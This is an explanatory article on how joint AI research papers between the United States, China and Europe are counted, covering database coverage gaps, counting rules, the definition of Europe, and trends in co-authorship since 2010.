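# AI research co-authorship between the United States, China and Europe

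## How joint papers between regions are counted

A scientific paper normally lists its authors and the university, company or institute where each of them works. A paper on artificial intelligence (AI) is a joint paper between the United States and China if its authors have workplaces in both countries. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, count such papers year by year to get a rough picture of how closely two research communities are connected.

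The United States, China and Europe make three pairings, which Mishra and Wang (2021), in *Convergence and Inequality in Research Globalization*, call transpacific (US–China), transatlantic (US–Europe) and Sino-European (China–Europe). The transatlantic partnership is older, but by Mishra and Wang's count, transpacific AI papers overtook transatlantic ones during the 2010s. The reliability of such a ranking depends on how the analyst defines AI, which authors' affiliations the database records, which countries count as Europe, and which total the analyst divides by. These choices are seldom reported with headline figures.

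### Which papers are about AI

Papers aren't labeled as AI research, so analysts must decide which ones to include. The simplest way is to search for keywords, but a fixed list becomes outdated as new subfields bring new vocabulary, and different lists select different sets of papers. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, cites work by Liu and colleagues, who compared several search strategies on one database and got collections that differed substantially in size and content. They concluded that no universally agreed definition exists.

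Many analysts use the subject labels that a database attaches to its papers to identify AI research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an online observatory of AI statistics. According to its methodological note *OpenAlex*, the observatory includes a paper if an automatic tagger has labelled it "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Work on computer vision or speech recognition is included only if it also has one of those two labels, so the OECD expects its results to be conservative.

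Other studies select papers from a list of conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their most visible work. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) takes 13 conferences from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected venues. Such a list captures the top of the field but leaves out the many ordinary papers, and two regions may well collaborate often on one kind of paper and rarely on the other.

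These choices greatly affect the count. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) counts 13,631 US–China papers from 2003 to 2022, using the AI category of Scopus, a subscription database. *AI entanglements*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, uses another database and counts 64,325 from 2010 to 2021, nearly five times as many in a shorter period. Both figures could be correct because they cover different collections of papers, so the difference between them is not evidence of growth.

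### From an affiliation to a country

Once the papers are chosen, software reads their affiliations, but many are missing. According to the OECD's *OpenAlex* note, institutional affiliations are available for only about 51% of the AI papers in OpenAlex, the free database that many recent studies use. The OECD warns that its collaboration figures may therefore be too low.

Missing affiliations affect counts of joint papers more than counts of domestic ones, because a joint paper is recognised only if the database records an affiliation from both regions. If the database captures each region's affiliation 90% of the time, independently of the other, it recognises 81% of joint papers, attributes 18% to a single region, and has no location for the remaining 1%.

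The gaps also vary between fields of AI. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the coverage of institutional data in one collection of conference papers. Coverage is almost complete for AAAI, a general AI conference, and 74% for NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference. It drops to 35% for ACL, which covers language processing, and to 17% for the robotics conference ICRA. A count based on that collection would show very little international work in robotics, even if there were a lot.

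Most studies leave out papers they cannot assign to a country or region. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, remove articles without geographical information before building their network of countries. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) records unresolved affiliations as unknown and excludes them from its shares. These exclusions do not distort percentages if the missing papers resemble the rest, which is hard to check.

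The country is usually determined by matching the institution's name, such as "Tsinghua University", to a register entry that has a country code. This method works poorly for multinational companies. Microsoft Academic Graph, the database behind Mishra and Wang's figures, credited company laboratories to the country of the headquarters, so Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counted as American. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan have their own country codes, so Hung uses "China" to mean mainland China only.

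These counts are based on where researchers work, which can differ greatly from where they come from. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that in studies of top AI papers, researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States. A paper by two Chinese-born colleagues in California counts as purely American. If one of them moves to Beijing, their next joint paper counts as a US–China paper. Under Mishra and Wang's rules, an author with posts in both Boston and Beijing can produce a US–China paper without any co-author.

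### Full and fractional counting

Mishra and Wang use full counting, which credits one whole paper to each region on a paper and to each pair of regions, regardless of how many authors each region has. In their example, a paper with two authors in the United States, three in China and one in Europe counts once for each region and once for each pair. Fractional counting instead divides a single unit of credit, usually among the authors.

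| Rule | United States | China | Europe | Each of the three pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | – |
| Fractional counting by region | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* uses another variant, which divides credit equally among a paper's distinct affiliations. If two American authors share a university, and three Chinese authors and one European author each work at a different institution, the paper has five affiliations. The United States then gets 1/5, China 3/5 and Europe 1/5.

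Fractional counting suits measuring how much each region produces, since the shares add up to the number of papers in the world. Full counting overstates the output of regions that often join large teams as a small partner. For example, a paper with one author in Europe and ten in China gives both regions the same credit. But whole papers are the natural unit for counting collaboration between regions. The OECD offers fractional figures for output, but for collaboration it counts only whether two countries share a paper.

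The price is double counting. The example paper adds one to all three pairings, so summing the pairings counts it three times. The number of distinct joint papers is

joint papers = transpacific + transatlantic + Sino-European − 2 × (papers with all three regions).

Adding up the counts for each pair of regions without correcting for papers that appear in more than one pair overstates how much joint work exists. The error grows as teams spread over more regions.

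### The databases

Microsoft Academic Graph was a free index that Microsoft built largely by machine and closed in 2021. OpenAlex, the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, inherited most of that index's records and was launched by the nonprofit OurResearch in January 2022. Web of Science and Scopus are older and commercial. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes both as favouring Western countries, the English language and established journals, and as often omitting conference proceedings and preprints (papers posted before peer review). This is a problem for AI, where much research appears at conferences. Dimensions, from the company Digital Science, has broader coverage than Web of Science and includes smaller national journals, according to research reviewed in *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science*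 (2024).

The best-documented gap in coverage is Chinese-language research. Microsoft Academic Graph favoured internationally oriented publications by design. OpenAlex was meant to be more inclusive, with modest success so far. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked it against a Chinese list of 1,987 core journals and found 37% of them. It had 24% of the articles in the journals it included. More than 94% of those articles came from Microsoft Academic Graph, so OpenAlex had added few of its own.

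The coverage also changes over time, which is a worse problem for studying trends. Zheng and colleagues found that China's English-language output in OpenAlex, across all fields, caught up with that of the United States in 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. This rise and fall does not appear in Web of Science or Scopus. They traced it to CNKI, China's largest national database, which supplied 60–70% of China's papers in OpenAlex between 2003 and 2011 and almost none by 2016. Nearly all the CNKI papers they checked were in Chinese but had the wrong language label. For some, OpenAlex had dropped every author except the first.

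Chinese-language articles presumably have few American or European co-authors, so losing them from OpenAlex hardly changes the number of joint papers but does reduce China's total. US–China papers could therefore rise as a share of China's output in OpenAlex between 2011 and 2016 merely because domestic papers had dropped out of that total.

OpenAlex also has gaps in its data for recent years. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, looked at 200 German institutions in journals that both databases cover about equally well. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, and the shortfall grew from 4.9% for papers published in 2020 to 8.2% for those published in 2024. Because OpenAlex assigns countries through institutions, a missing link can remove a country from a paper's record. The order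 of the institutions by output was almost identical in the two databases, so the gaps have little effect on rankings, but they make it harder to tell whether a small decline after 2020 is real. The OECD adds that OpenAlex's figures drop in 2024, largely because of changes in how the database collects and processes records.

Some AI research is missing or poorly labelled in OpenAlex. For 2020–2025, Lovakov and Sterligov found 91 papers from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a leading AI journal, in OpenAlex and 2,022 in Scopus. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024) reports that conference names in OpenAlex are often missing or ambiguous, so identifying them required a second database.

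### Where Europe ends

The United States and China are single countries, but the definition of Europe varies between studies. Hung uses the 27 current members of the European Union (EU27) and counts the United Kingdom separately for the whole period, including the years when it was a member. Gallo and colleagues use the EU28, which includes the United Kingdom. Other studies add Norway and Switzerland.

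Counting the United Kingdom separately from the EU can change which pairing ranks first. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises findings by Daniel Hook of Digital Science, who treated the United Kingdom and the EU27 as separate partners and found that China was the top AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. This method splits American work with Europe into two counts, and China has to exceed only the larger one to rank above both.

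Comparing China with individual European countries tilts the result further toward China. The 64,325 US–China papers that MERICS cites are nearly three times the number of US–UK papers, the next-largest pair. But if US papers with the rest of Europe came to about twice the US–UK number, the US–Europe total would roughly equal the US–China total. A paper with both British and German authors should count only once in the European total. The National Science Board also ranks countries individually, so US–China's first place in its ranking doesn't show whether US–China papers outnumber US–Europe papers.

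A paper by French and German authors can be counted as international or, if the EU is treated as a single unit, as domestic. Any total for a bloc depends on this choice, including Gallo and colleagues' finding that the EU28 taken together has more international collaborations than either the United States or China.

### Shares of what?

Reports often give joint papers as a percentage of one region's papers, so the figure depends on which region is chosen. The National Science Board counted 13,631 US–China AI papers, which are 10.2% of the 133,601 AI papers with an American author and 5.0% of the 274,096 with a Chinese author. The percentages differ only because China publishes more, so the gap is not evidence that one side is keener to collaborate.

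Joint papers make up a smaller share still when measured against all papers. There are 394,066 papers with an author in either country (the two countries' totals added, minus the joint papers, which would otherwise be counted twice), and 3.5% of them are joint. Including papers from the rest of the world would lower the figure further. Will Knight, writing for *WIRED*, used a share of all papers when he found US–China collaboration in 141 of 5,290 NeurIPS papers, just under 3%.

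The largest percentages come from dividing by international papers alone. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China* reports a British Council finding that 24% of the United Kingdom's AI collaborations involve China. That calculation leaves out papers by British authors alone, so the share of all British AI papers with a Chinese co-author is lower. Such shares also make a small country's partnerships look important. Gallo and colleagues counted 198 AI papers that France wrote with Italy in 2021 and 52 that it wrote with Tunisia, yet France accounted for about 5% of Italy's international papers and almost 15% of Tunisia's. Testing whether two countries write more papers together than expected for their size requires a null model, a randomised network for comparison.

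### What co-authorship leaves out

Researchers can depend heavily on one another without co-authoring a paper. Knight also found Llama, the language model that the American company Meta released for others to download and adapt, in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS. A Chinese team that builds on Llama uses a large amount of American work, but a count of joint papers leaves this out unless the paper also has an author in the United States. The same is true of shared code and datasets, and of advice credited in the acknowledgements.

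Company research is also thinly covered. Hung notes that American AI researchers have moved from universities to technology firms, whose results are less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If a company's staff in two countries develop a model together but publish nothing, no database will record their collaboration.

Some of the papers counted involved hardly any collaboration. Honorary authorship, the practice of adding a senior colleague or a funder who did little of the work, can turn a domestic paper into an international one. Under full counting, the honorary author's region then gets as much credit as the region of the people who ran the experiments.

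## US–China papers overtake US–Europe papers, 2010–2019

Europe was historically the largest scientific partner of the United States. In March 2021, Mishra and Wang published figures in which China was the largest partner in AI. Mishra worked at Stanford University and Wang at Microsoft Research. They used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database built by Microsoft.

They analysed 56 million articles published from 1980 to 2019 in twelve fields of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), by authors in 218 countries and territories. AI falls mainly within computer science, one of the twelve, but an article can count under several fields, so a paper on machine learning for new alloys may appear under both AI and materials science. Their version of the database listed all of an author's affiliations. Earlier versions listed only the main one, so studies based on them would find fewer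 joint papers.

### AI papers in 2019

The change came as Chinese research grew. China's share of AI output rose from 1.0% in the 1980s to 20.6% in the 2010s, while the United States' share fell from 56.9% to 20.0%.

Joint work also grew, and by 2019 transpacific papers made up 16.3% of American AI output and 15.7% of Chinese AI output. Transatlantic papers stayed at around 10% of American output throughout the decade, so in 2019 there were about 1.6 transpacific papers for every transatlantic one. Papers with authors in all three regions count towards both totals, so they don't affect which is larger. Sino-European papers took up a growing share of both regions' output, but each region still produced far more papers with the United States. By Mishra and Wang's measure of citation impact, transpacific papers had already overtaken transatlantic ones in 2015.

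Transatlantic work grew even at a steady 10% share, because American output was growing fast. The number of peer-reviewed American AI papers in the Scopus database rose 2.75-fold between 2014 and 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Report* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). If the transatlantic share held at 10% of a total growing at that rate, the number of transatlantic papers nearly tripled in those five years. International work was also becoming more common. Tang, Li and Ma (2021), in *Internationalizing AI*, found that 22.8% of co-authored AI papers in 2019 had authors in more than one country, up from 11.3% in 2006.

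Transpacific papers grew faster still, partly because China's total output grew faster than Europe's. In the same Scopus data, Chinese output rose 3.5-fold from 2014 to 2019, while the European Union's doubled. If American researchers had chosen foreign partners purely in proportion to how much each region published, the ratio of transpacific to transatlantic papers would still have risen by 75% over those five years (3.5 divided by 2).

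The two shares for 2019 also contain an estimate of how much each country published. They have the same numerator, the number of transpacific papers, so dividing one by the other leaves only the two national totals:

US output ÷ Chinese output = 15.7% ÷ 16.3% ≈ 0.96

In this database, the United States published about 96% as many AI papers as China in 2019. The ratio for the whole decade was almost the same (20.0 to 20.6, or 97%). Stanford HAI, which also used Microsoft Academic Graph for some of its counts, found that China had led in AI journal papers since 2017 and passed the United States in conference papers in 2019. Its counts agree that China was ahead, but show a much wider gap in journal papers, with China publishing 18.0% of the world total in 2020 and the United States 12.3%. This agreement is weak evidence because the database is the same and Mishra managed the AI Index programme.

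### Medicine and materials science

Across all STEM fields, US–China papers rose from 5.7% to 17.0% of Chinese output in the ten years to 2019. They were gaining on US–Europe papers but had not clearly passed them. The pattern varied widely between fields, and Mishra and Wang identified medicine and materials science as the extremes, with AI in between.

In medicine, US–Europe papers dominated, as they had for decades. Chinese researchers were collaborating more with colleagues abroad, and in 2019, 13.1% of China's medical papers had an American co-author and 5.4% had a European one. But there were still few of these papers compared with US–Europe papers.

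The shift went further in materials science than in AI. US–China papers overtook US–Europe papers in the middle of the decade, and by 2019 they made up 27.0% of American output and 17.3% of Chinese output. These shares imply that the United States published about 64% as many materials science papers as China. China–Europe papers were a slightly larger share of Europe's output than of China's, so Europe also published less than China in this field. Europe still wrote more materials science papers with the United States than with China.

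China was a larger partner for the United States in fields where it published more relative to US output, as one would expect from the number of papers alone. Three fields are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in funding or in where researchers trained.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Mishra and Wang acknowledge a weakness in the AI result. Their database credits company laboratories to the country where the company has its headquarters, so a paper by staff of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and a Beijing university counts as a collaboration between the United States and China.

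The rule has other effects too, and they don't all push the same way:

| Where the authors work | Counted by location | Counted by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Beijing and a Chinese university | Chinese | Transpacific |
| Microsoft in Beijing only | Chinese | American |
| Microsoft in Beijing and an American university | Transpacific | American |
| Microsoft in Cambridge and a British university | European | Transatlantic |

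The first row inflates the US–China count, and the third row reduces it. The last row inflates the US–Europe count because Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, is also credited to the United States.

The first case is common. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Team Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of Geographic Distance*, used the same database to measure how far apart co-authors work, and listed the pairs of institutions in different countries that wrote the most AI papers together. For 2010–2019, four of the top five pairs consisted of Microsoft and a Chinese university:

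| Microsoft's partner | Joint papers, 2010–2019 | Recorded distance |
|---|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China | 367 | 9,401 km |
| Peking University | 242 | 8,717 km |
| Tsinghua University | 227 | 8,715 km |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 140 | 12,215 km |

The database places Microsoft at its head office near Seattle, but Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing, as are Peking and Tsinghua universities. A collaboration within Beijing can therefore appear as one between the United States and China. The list doesn't show how many of the 976 papers involved Microsoft researchers in Beijing and how many involved those in the United States.

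Some transatlantic pairs in the same study look just as doubtful. The most frequent international partners before 1997, with 24 papers, were Bell Labs in the United States and Alcatel-Lucent in France. Alcatel-Lucent did not exist until a 2006 merger, which also made it the owner of Bell Labs. Another pair, from 1997–2009, is Princeton University and the German company Siemens, which had a research laboratory in Princeton.

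In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) read affiliations directly from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and counted Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, separately from the rest of Microsoft. From 2010 to 2023 the Beijing laboratory had 612 papers with academic partners and the rest of the company had 407, so Beijing accounted for about 60% of the combined total. Its share of papers with Chinese universities was presumably higher. But the rest of Microsoft also had strong links with Tsinghua and Peking universities, so some of the papers in the list of top pairs are probably real transpacific work.

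### How large the error could be

An exact correction would need the number of papers that Microsoft Research Asia wrote with Chinese universities and the total number of transpacific papers, both from the same collection. Neither Mishra and Wang nor Tang and colleagues give both figures. It is still possible to calculate how large an error would change the ranking.

In 2019, US–China papers made up 16.3% of American AI papers and US–Europe papers about 10%. About 39% of the US–China papers would have to be wrongly counted as such to account for this gap of about 6.3 percentage points.

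Tang and colleagues report about 42,000 AI papers with more than one affiliation in 2019, 38.4% of the total, so their collection held roughly 109,000 papers from that year. If a fifth of those were American, as in Mishra and Wang's figures for the decade, and 16.3% of the American papers had a Chinese partner, there were about 3,600 US–China papers. About 1,400 of them would have to be Chinese papers that only appeared to be US–China collaborations.

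Microsoft's four largest Chinese partnerships produced 976 papers in ten years, an average of just under 100 a year. The number in 2019 was surely higher, because the Beijing laboratory was growing. The laboratory's papers with academic partners at AAAI and IJCAI rose from 15 in 2011 to 80 in 2019, about 2.4 times the average for the five years that Yamauchi and Katsurai list in that period. If the four partnerships' output grew at the same rate, they produced around 230 papers in 2019, or 6% of the transpacific total.

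Other universities and companies would add to this, and IBM and Intel also had research laboratories in China. But the fifth pair on Tang and colleagues' list had 140 papers, so no pair outside the top five had more than that in the whole decade. A great many such pairs would be needed to reach 1,400 papers in a single year. These estimates combine figures from studies that define AI differently, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that large would not reverse the ranking for 2019.

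A few hundred misplaced papers could have made US–China papers appear to overtake US–Europe papers a year or more early, because the gap between the two counts was close to zero in the year they drew level.

### Whether Europe includes the United Kingdom

A less visible but possibly more important problem is that Mishra and Wang write sometimes of "Europe" and sometimes of the "EU", and never list the countries they mean. The United Kingdom belonged to the EU throughout the period they studied, but had left by the time they extracted their data in August 2020. If they used the EU's membership at that date, the US–Europe count omits every paper written only by American and British authors.

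Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), an article on a later edition of the AI Index, gives 9,660 US–China papers and 3,560 US–UK papers for 2021, so there were 37% as many US–UK papers. US–China papers made up 16.3% of American output in 2019. If the same ratio held in 2019, US–UK papers made up 6.0%. Adding them to the 10% for the rest of Europe would bring the US–Europe share to 16.0%, almost equal to the US–China share.

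The true addition would be smaller, because some papers by American and British authors also have a co-author elsewhere in Europe and are already counted. Mishra and Wang may well have included the United Kingdom from the start, in which case there is nothing to add. If they left it out, the lead would be too small to establish that US–China papers overtook US–Europe papers, because the transatlantic share is only a round figure.

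### A check against Scopus

The National Science Board, which publishes the American government's main statistics on science, assigns papers in Scopus to countries by the institutional addresses that authors give, rather than by the location of an institution's headquarters. A paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory should therefore count as Chinese if its authors give the Beijing address.

US–China is still the largest pair of countries in that count, so Microsoft's laboratory is not the reason that China ranks first among the United States' individual partners. The ten largest pairs all include the United States, China or both. The largest pair without either is the United Kingdom and Germany, with 2,166 papers, less than a sixth of the US–China number.

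The count treats European countries separately, so it does not show whether China also outranks Europe as a whole. US–China papers were 10.2% of American AI output in Scopus from 2003 to 2022, close to the US–Europe share of around 10% in Mishra and Wang's data for the 2010s. If the US–Europe share was similar in Scopus, the two pairings were about even over the whole period. That result would be equally consistent with US–China papers overtaking partway through and with the two pairings staying level throughout. Testing for an overtaking would require a yearly count of Scopus papers with at least one American and one European address.

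Scopus data cast doubt on the near-equality of American and Chinese output. *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, a brief by Boothby and Schneider from the US government's science statistics centre, counts 42,524 Chinese AI papers in 2022 and 12,642 American ones. The American total is 30% of the Chinese total, far below 96%. Three years of rapid Chinese growth can explain only part of this difference. From 2003 to 2022, a period that includes years when China published much less, the American total was still 49% of the Chinese total.

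The two databases also differ on how much Chinese research has foreign co-authors. According to Boothby and Schneider, 17% of China's AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had a co-author in another country. Mishra and Wang put the share with a US co-author at 15.7%. China had many partners besides the United States, so the two figures cannot both be right.

The most likely explanation is the choice of papers. Microsoft Academic Graph undercounts Chinese-language research, which lowers China's total much more than it lowers the number of joint papers. This raises the joint share. Crediting company laboratories in China to the United States also raises American output and lowers Chinese output, bringing the two totals closer.

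The 15.7% is best read as a share of the Chinese AI research that reaches an international audience, since it is too high as a share of everything Chinese AI researchers publish. This problem affects the ranking of the pairings less, because the ranking depends on the numbers of joint papers and not on China's total.

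## US–China and US–Europe papers since 2019

Mishra and Wang's figures end in 2019, when the number of US–China AI papers was still growing fast. Growth slowed sharply around 2020, but no later count shows a collapse. Until at least 2021, these papers made up a growing share of American output and a shrinking share of Chinese output. There is much less evidence on US–Europe papers, because nobody appears to have published a yearly count of them that goes past 2021.

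### The dip after 2019

The 2022 edition of Stanford's AI Index gave the first sign that the boom in US–China papers had ended. It reported that their number had quintupled since 2010, but that the 2021 total of 9,660 was slightly below the 2019 peak. Raymond Perrault, a co-chair of the index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the dip came from a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change.

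Joint papers between most other countries had also dipped, including those between the United States, Canada and Europe. Tension between the United States and China should reduce US–China papers but hardly affect US–Canada papers. Late indexing would lower every pair's count, and databases had had less than three months to add the last papers of 2021 when the edition appeared in March 2022. The pandemic, which stopped most travel to conferences, could also have affected all pairs.

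With another year of data, the next edition of the index shows slight growth instead of a slight fall, which suggests that some papers were indexed late. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* quotes that edition as reporting that US–China papers grew about fourfold from 2010 to 2021, and by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest yearly increase since 2010. If the increase was larger in every other year, the number rose every year and peaked in 2021, not 2019.

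The two editions also give different figures for growth since 2010 (fivefold in one and fourfold in the other), so the revision affected more than the latest year. Both show that growth nearly stopped after a decade of rapid increase, so that conclusion is safer.

### AI and the rest of science in 2021

US–China papers across all fields of science fell 5% in 2021, according to Japanese government analysts. *Nikkei Asia*, which covered their report, called it the first drop in 28 years. International papers overall rose 7% that year, so a worldwide disruption doesn't explain the drop.

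Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that the number of US–China AI papers had risen by about 3%. The two countries were still by far each other's largest foreign partners in AI research.

The 3% comes from ETO's Country Activity Tracker, an online tool. According to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), the tool takes the AI articles from a merged collection of over 270 million and credits each one to every country where an author's organisation is based. The Japanese analysts used data from the company Clarivate, and ETO warns that the two sources may not match exactly. Differences between the databases could therefore explain some of the gap between −5% and +3%.

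Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, compared fields more cleanly by using a single database, Scopus, to track the share of China's papers with a foreign co-author. Between 2018 and 2022, the share fell in every field she could analyse, including by 17.3 percentage points in psychology and 11.5 in neuroscience. Computer science was among the fields with the smallest declines, of about 3 to 6 points. This fits ETO's finding that AI held up better than science as a whole, although Wagner's figures cover all of computer science and all of China's foreign partners.

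ETO notes that the AI field as a whole was growing rapidly in 2021. The number of US–China papers rose more slowly, so their share of the field fell.

### A rising share of American papers and a falling share of Chinese papers

US–China collaboration can appear to grow or shrink depending on which country's output it is compared with. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, collected 496,577 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals. The share of American papers with a Chinese co-author rose, while the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author fell slightly from 2017 onwards. The study appeared in November 2026, but its data end in 2021, when their source, Microsoft Academic Graph, closed.

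Zhou and colleagues found that joint US–China papers rose as a share of American output but fell as a share of Chinese output. This means that the number of joint papers grew faster than American output but more slowly than Chinese output.

The two countries' outputs have continued to grow at very different rates. ETO counts 261,681 American and 459,932 Chinese AI articles in English from 2019 to 2024. American output grew 35% over that period and Chinese output 119%. The effect on the shares depends on how many joint papers there were:

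| Growth in US–China papers, 2019–2024 (hypothetical) | Change in their share of US output | Change in their share of Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −26% | −54% |
| 35% | 0% | −38% |
| 70% | +26% | −22% |
| 119% | +62% | 0% |

China's output of AI papers more than doubled in five years, so the number of US–China papers would have had to more than double as well to keep its share of that output. The share would therefore probably fall even if researchers in the two countries were collaborating more than before.

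ETO's data also give a rough upper limit on the shares. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, published by The National in January 2025, reported that ETO had counted more than 46,000 US–China AI papers over the previous decade. If all of them had appeared from 2019 to 2024, they would make up about 18% of American AI articles in those years and 10% of Chinese ones. The real shares are lower because many of the papers are older.

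That 10% limit is well below the 15.7% of Chinese output that Mishra and Wang reported for 2019, but the difference is not evidence of a decline. The United States and China published about equally in Mishra and Wang's database, whereas the American total in ETO's is 57% of the Chinese total, so the same number of joint papers makes up a smaller share of China's output in ETO's data.

The same arithmetic applies to recent reports that China is turning inward. Chuang (2026), in *China's research ties weaken as UK, Germany and the US expand cross-border papers*, describes a Chinese research community that appears to be drifting away from international collaboration. Wagner's totals for all fields show how a country can seem to do so while writing more international papers:

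| China's papers in Scopus, all fields | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Authors in China only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| With a foreign co-author | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| Share with a foreign co-author | 23% | 18% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The international share fell by about 5 percentage points, while the number of international papers rose by more than 60%. Wagner concludes that growth in domestic papers alone can lower the share, so it is a mistake to read the fall as withdrawal under political pressure. But her totals combine all partner countries, so papers with the United States could have fallen while papers with others grew.

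### Why 3% of NeurIPS papers cannot be compared with 16% of American papers

The newest count of US–China papers comes from NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* gives figures for two years:

| NeurIPS | US–China papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 134 | 4,497 | 2.98% |
| 2025 | 141 | 5,290 | 2.67% |

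The number rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%, so the share fell by about 0.3 percentage points. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, random variation would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. Knight, who made the count, calls the level fairly constant, which is a reasonable reading of two years' data.

He used Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to write a program that searched the author lists for American and Chinese institutions, and he checked as many of the results as he could by hand. Such a search misses papers if an institution is absent from its list or appears under an unfamiliar name. It can also wrongly include papers if it counts an American company's Beijing laboratory as American.

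A reader who puts Knight's 3% next to Mishra and Wang's 16.3% for 2019 might think that collaboration has fallen by four-fifths. But Knight divided by all the papers at the conference, and Mishra and Wang divided by American papers only. Their figure can be converted to a share of all papers by multiplying it by the American share of world output, which was 20.0% in the 2010s:

16.3% × 20.0% ≈ 3.3% of all AI papers

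On the same denominator, the two figures are almost equal.

Knight's count of 141 papers cannot be converted to a share of American papers without knowing how many NeurIPS papers have an American author. The share would be 16.3% if only 865 papers did, about one in six at the conference, but the number of American papers is almost certainly much higher. If 40% of the papers had an American author, for example, 6.7% of American papers would have a Chinese co-author.

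That rate could still be lower than in 2019, or it could reflect a lasting difference between NeurIPS and the ordinary journals and conferences that make up most of Mishra and Wang's data. A count for NeurIPS 2019 by the same method would settle the question.

### Differences between fields of AI

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, which covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences sorted into five groups, suggests that the US–China share of international collaboration is unusually small in machine learning. In 2020–2024, the US–China pair accounted for about 12.4% of all international collaboration at these conferences, more than any other pair of countries. Its share was highest, at about 15%, in research on the web and information retrieval (the technology behind search engines). In machine learning it was only about 8%, less than the shares for the United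 Kingdom and Germany, presumably each paired with the United States.

These percentages are shares of international collaboration, not of all papers. In three of the five groups, between 31% and 40% of papers in 2020–2024 had authors in more than one country, and 12.4% of those is roughly 4% to 5% of all papers. This conversion is approximate because a paper with authors in three countries counts toward three country pairs, but the result is not far from the 3% at NeurIPS.

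The study also reports that international collaboration in machine learning fell steeply after 2020, and suggests that worsening US–China relations were the cause. The share of machine learning co-author pairs who work in different countries dropped to 4.95%, far below the share in the other groups.

Part of the decline in this measure comes from larger teams. One foreign member makes the only pair in a two-person team international, but only four of the ten pairs in a five-person team. Teams at these conferences have grown considerably. In the group labelled AI, the average rose from 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. The share of international pairs can therefore fall while the share of international papers rises, as has happened in most of the groups since the early 2010s.

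Team size doesn't explain why machine learning fell so much further than the rest, but missing affiliations might. The share of machine learning papers with a company among the authors' employers also dropped in 2020–2024, to 11.4%, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* suggests a separate explanation, companies' changing research priorities. Missing affiliations would lower both figures, since a paper without them appears neither international nor industrial. The study takes its affiliations from OpenAlex, where such gaps are common. For instance, the study's list of the most cited papers has no institution for the first author of the NeurIPS paper on PyTorch, a widely used programming library. That paper is from 2019, so this example doesn't show that the gaps grew after 2020.

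The 8% share for the US–China pair is more reliable than the reported collapse because it is measured relative to other country pairs, so gaps in the data that affect all countries equally don't change it.

### Claims of a split after 2022

Two studies with data up to 2024 or later seem to point in opposite directions. In the findings by Hook that Ellis summarises, China is the top AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU27, despite global tensions. By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million papers in Web of Science, describe the years since 2022 as a time of "strategic bifurcation". They divide the history of the field into four phases:

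| Years | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | A network led by the West, with a single centre |
| 2010–2016 | The rise of China and the emergence of a second centre |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain |
| 2022–2025 | Strategic bifurcation |

These two accounts can both be right. Hook ranks partners by size, so China can stay in first place while the number of joint papers falls, as long as it stays ahead of the next partner. Zhang and colleagues study who connects with whom across the whole network and which countries hold central positions. A network can separate into two clusters while the links between them keep growing, if the links inside each cluster grow faster.

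The third phase fits the AI Index well, since the highest count in both editions falls within it, in 2019 or 2021. The evidence for a break in 2022 is harder to judge, because ETO's figure is for 2021, Zhou and colleagues' data end before 2022, and Knight's two counts begin after it. The phase boundaries are also a matter of interpretation, because a gradual change has no natural starting year. One count suggests that Europe passed the United States as China's larger partner in 2022. If so, the split can't be a general separation of China from the West.

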